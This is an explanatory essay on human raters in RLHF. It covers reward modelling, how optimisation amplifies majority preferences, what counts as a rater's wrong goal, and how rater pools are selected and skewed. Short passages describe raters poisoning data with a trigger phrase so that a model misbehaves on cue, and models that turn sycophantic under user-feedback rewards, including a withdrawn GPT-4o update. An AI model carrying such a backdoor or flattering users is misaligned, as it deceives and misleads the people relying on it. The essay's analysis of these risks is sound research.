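# Unrepresentative, Biased and Malicious Human Raters in RLHF, and How to Screen Them

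## How human ratings shape what a model learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its output. People called raters (also annotators, labelers or evaluators) compare the model's answers and record which they prefer. Training then moves the model towards answers that such people would probably rate highly. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), the method took its modern form in 2017 and became the main way of turning a large language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

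RLHF is appealing because most people can pick the clearer or more tactful of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for clarity or tact. But relying on these judgments means that training has access only to what raters marked as good, so a model can pick up whatever influenced their ratings. That might be the outlook of an unrepresentative group, a prejudice, a wish to finish quickly and get paid, or a plan to sabotage the model. How much of this influence reaches the finished model depends on how the ratings are processed and used in training.

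### Comparisons, rewards, policy

The machinery has three steps, which developers usually repeat in rounds.

Developers begin by collecting comparisons. The starting model has already been trained on a large body of text and, usually, on example answers that show it how to respond to requests. It produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater chooses between them. Some interfaces also let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts that raters in Anthropic's early work placed each pair on an eight-point scale with no option of a tie. The developers still reduced each rating to a win or a loss before training on it, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

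Even a large set of comparisons covers only a sliver of the answers a model could give. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts on answers they never saw. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. A statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

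Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change these probabilities. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

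According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on the subject, that one number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used. The formula also cannot distinguish a pool in which seven raters out of ten always choose A and the other three always choose B from a pool in which every rater picks A seven times in ten. Both produce the same reward gap, although only the first contains a minority that consistently prefers B.

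The last step trains the language model itself. At this stage the literature calls it the policy, because it is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. Training raises the probability of answers with high rewards. Left unchecked this tends to go wrong, since the reward model is only an estimate and some strange answers will score well by accident. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the quantity to maximize as

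average reward − β × D(π, π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another), and β sets how heavily drift counts. The policy that maximizes this has a neat form:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for an answer y by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The exponential comes from a logarithm inside the divergence. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

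### How a lean becomes near-uniform behaviour

The exponential can greatly amplify a modest tendency among raters. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model was equally likely to give either.

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.1, the best policy then favours A over B by exp(0.85/0.1), or about 4,800 to 1 using the unrounded gap. The trained model would give B roughly once in 4,800 answers, even though 30% of raters preferred it.

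The value of β in this example is typical. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1. It also proves that, in general, the best policy raises the raters' preference shares to the power 1/β, which is the 10th power when β is 0.1 and the 100th when β is 0.01. The table shows the result for several splits, again with equal starting odds.

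| Raters preferring A | Odds for A at β = 1 | Odds for A at β = 0.1 | Odds for A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | about 4 × 10^17 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 | about 6 × 10^36 to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | about 2 × 10^60 to 1 |

With no penalty, the policy gives A every time, even in the 51% row, because A's reward is higher. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but vanish from the model's output, "preference collapse". Their argument holds even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly.

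The β = 1 column reproduces the raters' own split, but raising β also preserves more of the starting model's biases. If that model produced B 100 times as often as A, the raters' 70% preference for A would only reduce B's lead to about 43 to 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same ratings would put A ahead by about 48 to 1. β therefore controls both how strongly the output favours the majority's choice and how close it stays to the starting model. Slocum and colleagues propose using two separate settings, one for the variety of the output and one for closeness to the starting model. They prove that suitable values can match the population's preferences, apart from any remaining influence of the starting model.

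In their experiments, though, the best results lay between standard training and full proportionality. One likely reason is that much of the disagreement among raters is random error. They put the rate of disagreement at 37% in HH-RLHF, the dataset of human comparisons they trained on. If seven raters in ten spot a mistake in an answer and three miss it, nobody wants a model that makes the mistake 30% of the time. Amplifying the majority's preference then corrects the error, as a majority vote would. But it does harm when the minority's view was worth keeping, and more harm when the majority was pursuing the wrong thing.

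In practice, models stop short of these extremes because the formula describes the end point of perfect optimization, and developers can halt training well before it. Xiao and colleagues infer from public remarks that OpenAI has used early stopping in this way. In their own example, which is milder than the table, people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and the model expresses that preference at 90 to 10. Early stopping limits how far the policy moves toward the end point but does not change the end point itself.

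Some of the narrowing shows up in real models. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and asked it for 100 very short stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship, even though raters are very unlikely to have had strong views about a fictional doctor's name.

### Shortcuts and clicks

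That experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO uses β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), a quantity computed from the policy itself, as the reward and fits it directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Slocum and colleagues show that DPO has the same best policy as RLHF, so the arithmetic of the 70/30 example also applies to DPO.

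Besides paying raters, companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users, and some training methods need only such a mark on a single answer. These clicks can change a model's behavior a lot. *What is RLHF*, a guide from Toloka, a company that sells training data, says that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after an added reward based on user feedback had made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

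### Where human judgment enters in 2026

In 2022, human comparisons were close to the centre of the training process. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps: it trained the model on example answers, fitted a reward model to human choices, and then applied reinforcement learning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how recipes have changed since then. By 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was training its R1 model mainly by large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Several 2026 recipes train from about six to more than ten specialist models, then train one general model to imitate them all.

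Models now also learn from signals other than human comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests, without a human rater. For other tasks, a language model can compare the answers, a method called AI feedback. It has spread in large part because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

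Scoring with a rubric falls between checking an answer and judging it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics that break the quality of an answer into written criteria. An AI judge scores each criterion, and the scores are combined into a reward. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), while others are softer principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity.

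Companies still use human raters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data among the material used after initial training and says that users' chats with Gemini apps help train its models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, mentions information that users and human trainers provide or generate.

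None of these documents gives the proportions of human and AI preference data, and the balance in the newest models is not public. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says that AI feedback has become the default, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage. Academic comparisons often find that AI feedback, which is cheaper, is about as good, especially on chat. Some later work finds that a mixture does best, with people rating the hard cases and a model rating most of the rest.

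Even when no rater compares answers, human judgment usually enters at an earlier stage. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for having a model criticize and compare answers, people write the principles that the model applies. Most rubric-based systems take their rubrics from human annotators or commercial models, according to *C2* (2026). *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes its own rubrics for judging long research reports. The model learns to do this partly by earning a reward when a rubric ranks the report that human annotators preferred above the one they rejected. A rater's mistaken aim could influence such a system even if the rater never scored an answer from the final model. AI judges may pass on the influence of older ratings in much the same way, since many went through preference training.

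Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI data is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The rule is sensible when raters err in different directions, because their errors then tend to cancel. It fails when raters err in the same direction, because the human data is then biased too, and collecting more ratings from the same pool reduces only the noise.

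Casper and colleagues listed three problems with evaluators who may pursue the wrong goals, and classed all three as tractable. First, it is difficult to select representative people and get good feedback from them. Second, some evaluators hold harmful biases and opinions. Third, individual evaluators can poison the data, for example by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a chosen trigger phrase appears, so that the model learns to misbehave on that cue. The first two problems can shift the overall split of votes, and the exponential then amplifies the shift. Poisoning can succeed with far fewer people, because the attacker may be the only one voting on prompts that contain a phrase nobody else uses.

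## When a rater's goal counts as wrong

Casper and colleagues introduce these three problems by remarking that people can pursue harmful goals "either innocently or maliciously", but they do not define a wrong goal. A workable definition is that a rater's goal is misaligned when her judgments serve an aim other than the one for which the developer collected them. Her reason for taking the job does not matter, so a rater who works only for the money but judges carefully is aligned. If she always clicks the left-hand answer to get through more items per hour, she is misaligned, even if her opinions are impeccable. Casper and colleagues group such corner-cutting with mistakes of attention, but under this definition it is a wrong goal, because the rater is aiming for speed.

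### Bad ratings from good aims

A bad rating is weak evidence that the rater has a bad goal, because some raters share the developer's goal but cannot judge the task. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Companies sometimes cause this problem themselves. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a report that Google told an outsourcing firm not to let its reviewers skip prompts outside their expertise. Under earlier guidelines, reviewers were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics. A well-meaning rater who cannot skip such a task has to judge the answer by how it sounds.

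Other raters are able to judge the task but make mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the resulting disagreement noise, meaning unwanted variation that hides the right label, and recommends fixing the mistake or clarifying the instructions. Still other raters have no opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because a question demands one. A rater who has to score a routine greeting may well give such an answer. That rater has no competing goal, so only the question needs correcting.

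In principle, a conversation about a wrong rating could distinguish four kinds of rater. A rater who made a mistake would change the rating once shown the error. One who couldn't judge the answers would change it if someone explained the matter well enough. One with no opinion wouldn't care either way, and a misaligned rater would understand the point and keep the rating. But a preference dataset records only the choice, and all four raters can make the same one.

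A rater who disagrees with others does not necessarily have the wrong goal. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people rated each pair of answers. Raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the model gives one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Two raters could prefer different answers here without either making a mistake. Calling either rater's goal wrong would require knowing what the developer wanted the ratings for.

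### Three jobs a rater might have

Developers often leave that unclear. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs that raters might be doing.

Raters may *extend* the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. In this role, a good rater answers as the developer would, and the developer is free to overrule her. Coyne finds this role in the InstructGPT paper, which describes aligning the language model to "our preferences", meaning the researchers' own and, by proxy, OpenAI's.

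Raters may supply *evidence* about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community believes, such as whether people find a word offensive. In both cases, a developer who ignores the ratings is ignoring information. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

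Raters may instead hold *authority*, meaning that a rating counts because of who gave it, as a vote does, whether or not it is correct. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

The choice affects every stage of collecting ratings. Two common checks on raters are gold questions, to which the developer already has an answer, and how much raters agree with each other. Coyne argues that both are inappropriate when the ratings are meant to express a population's views, because people in a population can be expected to disagree.

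| Raters' job | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People likely to answer as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold questions; agreement among raters | One verdict per item, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Usually one verdict per item |
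| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check fits | Keep the proportions of each view |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither check fits | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

The authority model is the least familiar, and Coyne answers three objections to it. One is that authority belongs to parents and legal systems, and is too grand a word for people making low-stakes comparisons at computer screens. He replies that he means only an ability, not based on superior knowledge, to give others somewhat binding reasons even when they disagree. Another objection is that developers ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, so a rating can only be a reason to *believe*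 something about the answer. Coyne responds that many such questions are so open-ended that answering them is closer to deciding than to reporting. If the question is just which answer the rater prefers, she need not be giving evidence of anything.

The last objection is that raters answer to the developer and so cannot have authority over it. Coyne points to governments, which set up independent agencies and then submit to their supervision. This shows that a developer could create a panel with real authority, but not that any developer has done so. Independent agencies are usually backed by law, whereas a company can end its contract with a rating panel, and Coyne himself says that developers seldom give explicit consent.

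Raters can serve as both evidence and authority. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are drawn at random. Raters cannot serve as both an extension of the developer and an authority, because selecting them for their agreement with the developer destroys the independence their authority would depend on. Serving as an extension usually conflicts with serving as evidence too, unless the developer's goal is itself to track the facts or the community's views.

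When instructions leave the goal unclear, raters decide for themselves what it is. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this to mean company policy, her own view or her community's. An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, suggests how much instructions matter. They split 60 people at random into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.20 in the group that labelled by personal feeling, 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 in the group with only a short definition of hate speech, so the short definition did not produce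 a shared standard.

Coyne advises splitting rating into separate questions and choosing the raters' job for each. Developers have a fair claim to decide their product's tone, so extension suits questions of style. Raters should provide evidence about facts when the question is about medication doses, and evidence about a community when it is about offensive language. He assigns political controversies to authority, including whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That last assignment is debatable, since who won is a matter of fact. Coyne accepts that it is, but argues that whether the model should decline to answer is a question of democratic legitimacy.

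### Four hard cases

A conservative rater on a mostly liberal panel might mark down an answer about gun control that her colleagues like. If her job is to extend the developer's judgment, she errs whenever she departs from what the developer would have chosen. The same standard applies to her colleagues, even though they are the majority. If the question is whether a statistic in the answer is correct, her politics matters only if it distorts her reading of the statistic. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, her honest opinion is evidence, and removing her as an outlier makes the estimate worse. She would be misaligned only if the developer had asked what *most people* think and she gave her own view anyway. Under the authority model, she is doing her job as long as her view is within the range of reasonable ones. If the panel has too few people like her, whoever recruited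 it made the mistake.

The next rater follows guidelines against her own conscience. According to Business Ghana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, which carries a Business Insider investigation, Elon Musk's company xAI instructed raters in a training document to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". A rater who objects to that instruction but applies it faithfully does what the extension model requires. If she is there to provide evidence about harm or as a sample of her community, she is misaligned, because she gives the developer's opinion instead of her own. Under the authority model she has given up her vote, although most of the blame lies with a company that appoints representatives and then dictates their answers. If the company then presented the results as the public's choice, it would appear to give up responsibility that it had kept. High agreement would not expose the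 problem, because it does not show how many raters believe in the guidelines they apply. In the hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines brought average agreement to 94%.

Suppose a colleague of hers thinks the policy is unjust and secretly flips his labels, passing what the policy forbids. If his job is to extend the developer's judgment, his work is misaligned, however good his reasons. He may still be morally right, since "misaligned" describes how his ratings relate to their purpose. If his labels are instead meant as evidence of whether an answer is harmful, or whether his community would object to it, he is being truthful as long as they give his sincere view, and lying if he reversed that view as well.

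Under the authority model, a rater who disagrees with the policy is entitled to one honest vote against it and no more, because being right doesn't give him the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher Estlund calls inferring one from the other the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Exaggerating a vote to pull the result further is a separate matter, which depends on how the training method counts votes.

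The same fallacy can arise when laypeople outvote an expert. Suppose one pharmacist rejects a dosage that ten laypeople approve. If the ratings are meant to track the facts, the pharmacist is probably right, but nobody's goal is misaligned. The laypeople lack knowledge, and the developer has chosen a poor way to combine ratings. Majority voting finds the truth only under certain conditions, which Condorcet's jury theorem makes precise. If 11 raters err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more such raters makes it worse. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original assumptions, and that the theorem could also be used to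 justify a panel made up only of experts.

Under the extension model, the pharmacist's rating takes precedence if the developer would defer to pharmacists, as most presumably would. If the target is what the community believes about the dose, the ten laypeople's ratings are better evidence, whether or not they are right about the dose.

Philosophers disagree about when expertise justifies authority. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund argues that it does so only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The dispute hardly matters for the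 dosage, because few reasonable people doubt that pharmacists know more about doses, so the expert could prevail on either view. It matters a great deal for questions like how a model should discuss abortion, where people dispute who the experts are.

### Can better selection solve the problem?

By calling these problems tractable, Casper and colleagues mean that better methods could address them within RLHF. A fundamental problem, in their sense, is one that developers could overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. An appendix gives their reasons, at one sentence per problem. For unrepresentative raters and for harmful biases, the remedy is "studying and improving the selection and training of evaluators". For poisoned data it is better selection and quality assurance. They cite no case in which these remedies have worked. The argument also needs three premises that they leave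 unstated:

1. Developers can specify who the right raters are.
2. Developers can find those people and verify that they rate as intended.
3. The honest ratings of those people determine the right reward.

The main objection to the claim that developers can specify the right raters is that the choice is partly political. Steingrüber and Baum describe RLHF as a technique for putting norms into a system, which leaves open whose norms they should be. Experts or the public could choose them. Knowing which norms were correct would justify the choice, but reasonable people disagree both about the norms and about whether a single correct set exists. A developer can avoid this problem by declaring its own judgment the target, but it can then no longer claim to speak for the public. Coyne's division of labour also helps, because some questions have an obvious target. But someone still has to decide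 how much weight to give tone against accuracy, or helpfulness against harm. Coyne responds by asking whether extension, evidence or authority should govern that decision, but someone then has to choose among those three.

A rater's goal is also hard to verify, because tests record ratings and developers have to infer the goal from them. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. She can give the same answers for months and pass every consistency check, because she has a real preference about the wrong thing. To catch her, a developer would have to interview raters about how they read the criteria, or test statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

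In Coyne's table, gold questions and agreement scores work best when raters extend the developer's judgment, and neither fits when the target is a population's will. Developers therefore have the fewest tools for checking whether a dissenter is sincere in the case where they most need to know. Röttger and colleagues note that in such surveys of belief, a genuine difference of opinion can look the same as an error.

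"Tractable" can fairly be read as less than "perfectly solvable", since Casper and colleagues also apply it to simple human mistakes while conceding that nobody can eliminate them. On that reading, the label fits bias and carelessness well, because catching most of the bad raters removes most of the harm. It fits poisoning less well, because a single attacker who gets through may be enough to do the damage.

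Even with perfectly selected raters, RLHF would still assume that honest ratings determine the right reward. Casper and colleagues give a counterexample with just one evaluator. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to her. Answers of type B are worth 10, but she recognises their value only 40% of the time and otherwise scores them 0. A therefore wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons, and a model trained on her choices learns to prefer A because the comparisons don't record how much an answer wins by. Yet even by her own scores, B is worth 4 on average (0.4 × 10).

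The problem gets worse with many raters, and here Casper and colleagues come close to undermining their own argument. They treat finding representative raters as tractable, but list as fundamental the problem that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans". A more representative panel will usually disagree more, so solving the first problem makes the second harder. In their appendix, they call the limitation "trivial" and attribute it to AI alignment in general rather than to RLHF. That is hard to square with their own definition of a fundamental problem, which implies that some other method could overcome it.

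Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on their two datasets and found that the models scored one answer above the other about as decisively when raters were split as when they agreed. This happened even when training used every individual rating instead of the majority's choice. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer was better at identifying the pairs that split raters. Developers can preserve the disagreement this way, but they still need a rule for acting on it, and voting rules have limits.

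The objection is weaker when the target is the developer's own policy, since a company can choose a single position. Röttger and colleagues' result with detailed guidelines suggests that raters can learn to apply such a policy quite uniformly, so the case for tractability is strong in that setting.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that even sincere, coherent and widely shared preferences can be the wrong thing to learn. People say they want accuracy but reward answers that agree with them, so even a perfectly representative panel could train a model to flatter. They propose making competence the objective, with factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits that no preference can override, and leaving room for differing values within those limits. They would judge medical advice by what happens to patients and a business plan by whether the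 business survives, rather than by what raters think.

This is persuasive for requests that eventually have a result to check the answer against. Many requests to a chatbot never have one, or have several that conflict. Kazeev and Phan's example is educational advice, which could be scored by the student's later earnings, her autonomy or its effect on civic cohesion. They let the user's goal decide which measure applies, and where the goal itself is disputed, they treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off between values. This leaves open who is entitled to make that trade-off, which the choice of raters was supposed to settle.

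## Choosing raters who represent the right people

A developer who wants ratings to reflect a population's views needs a representative pool, meaning a set of raters among whom the relevant views are as common as they are in that population. If 30% of the population would object to an answer, roughly 30% of the raters should too. Checking whether a pool is representative requires naming the population first, and developers have named different ones.

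### Representative of whom?

Raters can be chosen to represent a product's users. *LaMDA* (2022), on an early Google chatbot, acknowledged that its crowdworkers might not reflect the user base and included too many people aged 25 to 34. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used the US population as its standard, comparing the people hired to provoke its models into bad behaviour with census data. A developer can also choose raters who share the company's own views.

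These populations can want different things. Suppose a model helps landlords sort rental applications. Its users are landlords, the people it affects are mostly tenants, and the citizens include many homeowners who are neither. Raters who represented landlords perfectly could still reward answers that tenants would hate. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply the methods of survey research to rating work. They ask in a footnote whether the relevant population is the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects, and leave the question to later work.

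Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, told Wired in February 2025 that models should adapt to the user, including a slight bias toward Donald Trump "because he won the popular vote", according to an investigation carried by Business Ghana. His proposal refers to two populations, a model's users and the country's voters. Slightly more than half of the people who voted in 2024 chose someone other than Trump, so a rater pool that mirrored the electorate would not obviously favor him.

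Developers usually match a pool of raters to the population it should represent by demographics, such as age, gender and ethnicity. But they need attitudinal representation, which means the pool has the same mix of views as the population. Developers use demographics as a stand-in because a census records people's ages but not their opinions of chatbot answers.

Raters who match a population's demographics may not match its politics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset collected at Meta. From its 672 American raters, the researchers picked 350 whose mix of ages, genders and ethnicities was close to their targets. Of those 350, 33.7% called themselves left-leaning and 14.5% right-leaning, though US presidential elections are usually close. The figures for all 672 were 32.8% and 16.8%, so balancing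 the demographics made the political skew slightly worse.

Nationality can be a poor guide too. The same researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday requests. The answers reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the overall spread was similar in all five. The researchers suspect this is because the requests were everyday and non-political. For prompts like these, hiring raters from more countries may add little variety of values.

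How many raters a developer needs from each side depends on the target. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" for controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who approve should be the same on both sides. Because the developer compares percentages within each side, the sides don't have to be represented in proportion to their share of the population, but each needs enough raters to measure its percentage. The 350 Americans include about 118 on the left and 51 on the right. If half of each group approved of an answer, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for the left and 14 for the right, even if both groups were random samples. A developer using Stray's rule would therefore want to recruit extra conservatives.

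### How a pool drifts from its population

Recruiters start from a sampling frame, the list of people they can reach. For raters this is usually the membership of a platform such as Upwork, Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, and anyone outside it cannot take part. Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that Mechanical Turk's workers are younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. Recruiters can then set quotas, which are target numbers for each kind of person, but quotas control only the proportions of the characteristics the recruiter counts.

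After that, people decide for themselves whether to accept the work. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, who is more likely than most people to sign up for labelling photos of possible violations and also more likely to see a violation in them. Self-selection of this kind distorts the results whenever willingness to rate goes together with a tendency to rate one way. Survey statisticians have a formula for the size of the error:

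pool average − population average = Cov(willingness, rating) / average willingness

Here Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half the population would call a certain joke offensive, and 2% of those people are willing to work as raters, compared with 3% of everyone else. The covariance is −0.0025 and the average willingness is 0.025. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.1, so the share of raters who call the joke offensive is 10 points too low, at 40%. Hiring ten times as many people in the same way would still give 40%.

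Eckman and colleagues suggest correcting for unrepresentative raters by weighting their answers, as surveys do. For example, 66% of Anthropic's red team, the 324 people hired to provoke its models, had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census figures. To restore the balance, each graduate would count as about half a person and each non-graduate as about two. This would reduce precision. By the standard formula, the weighted team would provide only as much information as about 218 people counted equally. Weighting also works only for characteristics that the developer has recorded, and some crowdworkers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy.

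An accurate table of who the raters are can still misrepresent whose ratings the model is trained on, because some raters supply far more ratings than others. About 50 of the 324 red-teamers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

### Who rated for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

OpenAI published an unusually full account of how it chose the raters for InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, after putting candidates through four checks:

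1. Candidates flagged sensitive material, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content, in texts that the researchers had already labelled. OpenAI measured how often they agreed with the researchers.
2. They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured agreement with the researchers.
3. They wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
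4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two checks and 6 out of 7 on the third, then made the final choice by judgment. It added the fourth check because it wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive speech about many groups, but said it could not, for legal reasons, hire contractors by demographic criteria.

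OpenAI asked its raters about their demographics in a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 responded. Casper and colleagues used this survey to report that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. The published nationality percentages (22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American) are consistent with 18 people answering that question, which would mean four Filipino and four Bangladeshi raters. The 47.4% aged 25 to 34 were nine of the 19 respondents. More than half of the team may be missing from the results, so they support little beyond the claim that the raters were mostly young and often from outside the United States.

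The agreement checks probably shaped the pool's opinions more directly than the raters' nationalities did. Suppose there are two equally large groups of candidates, and purely because their values differ, members of the first agree with the researchers on 80% of test items and members of the second on 70%. If passing a 50-item test requires at least 75% agreement, about 81% of the first group would pass but only 22% of the second. The 10-point difference in agreement would turn an evenly split pool into one split about 79% to 21%.

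OpenAI's cutoffs were soft, and they surely screened out some people for carelessness or poor English. But the test items included political and judgmental material, on which careful people disagree. Casper and colleagues see "a clear selection effect" in this procedure. They mention it while discussing findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though they say the exact cause of that bias is unclear.

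Casper and colleagues report that Anthropic's raters from the same year were 68% white, hired from an initial group that was 82% white. The census figure that Anthropic used for its red team was 75.8%, so hiring moved the white share from above the national figure to below it. The raters were closer to the population on other characteristics, such as sex. These raters worked on the HH-RLHF dataset, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues count 115 of them.

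### PRISM and Community Alignment

Academic and corporate researchers have since tried to recruit more varied pools. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants talked to 21 language models and scored each answer on a sliding scale. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was, and linked every score to a detailed profile of the participant.

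Prolific could supply samples for the United Kingdom and the United States matched to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender, with a minimum of 300 people each. Elsewhere the researchers ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that kept the most active countries from dominating. Even so, the two matched samples were somewhat skewed compared with recent census figures. The full pool still leaned white, Western and educated, and contained only English speakers.

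Community Alignment is larger, with 3,603 raters in the five countries of Meta's survey and 233,319 comparisons. It aimed to represent people who use generative AI in each country, rather than all citizens. A data-labelling company recruited the raters at $28 to $90 an hour, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the sample fell short of this aim. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, which often led to late or incomplete work. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, partly because everyone had to read instructions in English. Among the American raters, 77% had finished a degree or other post-secondary course. A second round of recruitment in late 2025 targeted the groups that the first had missed.

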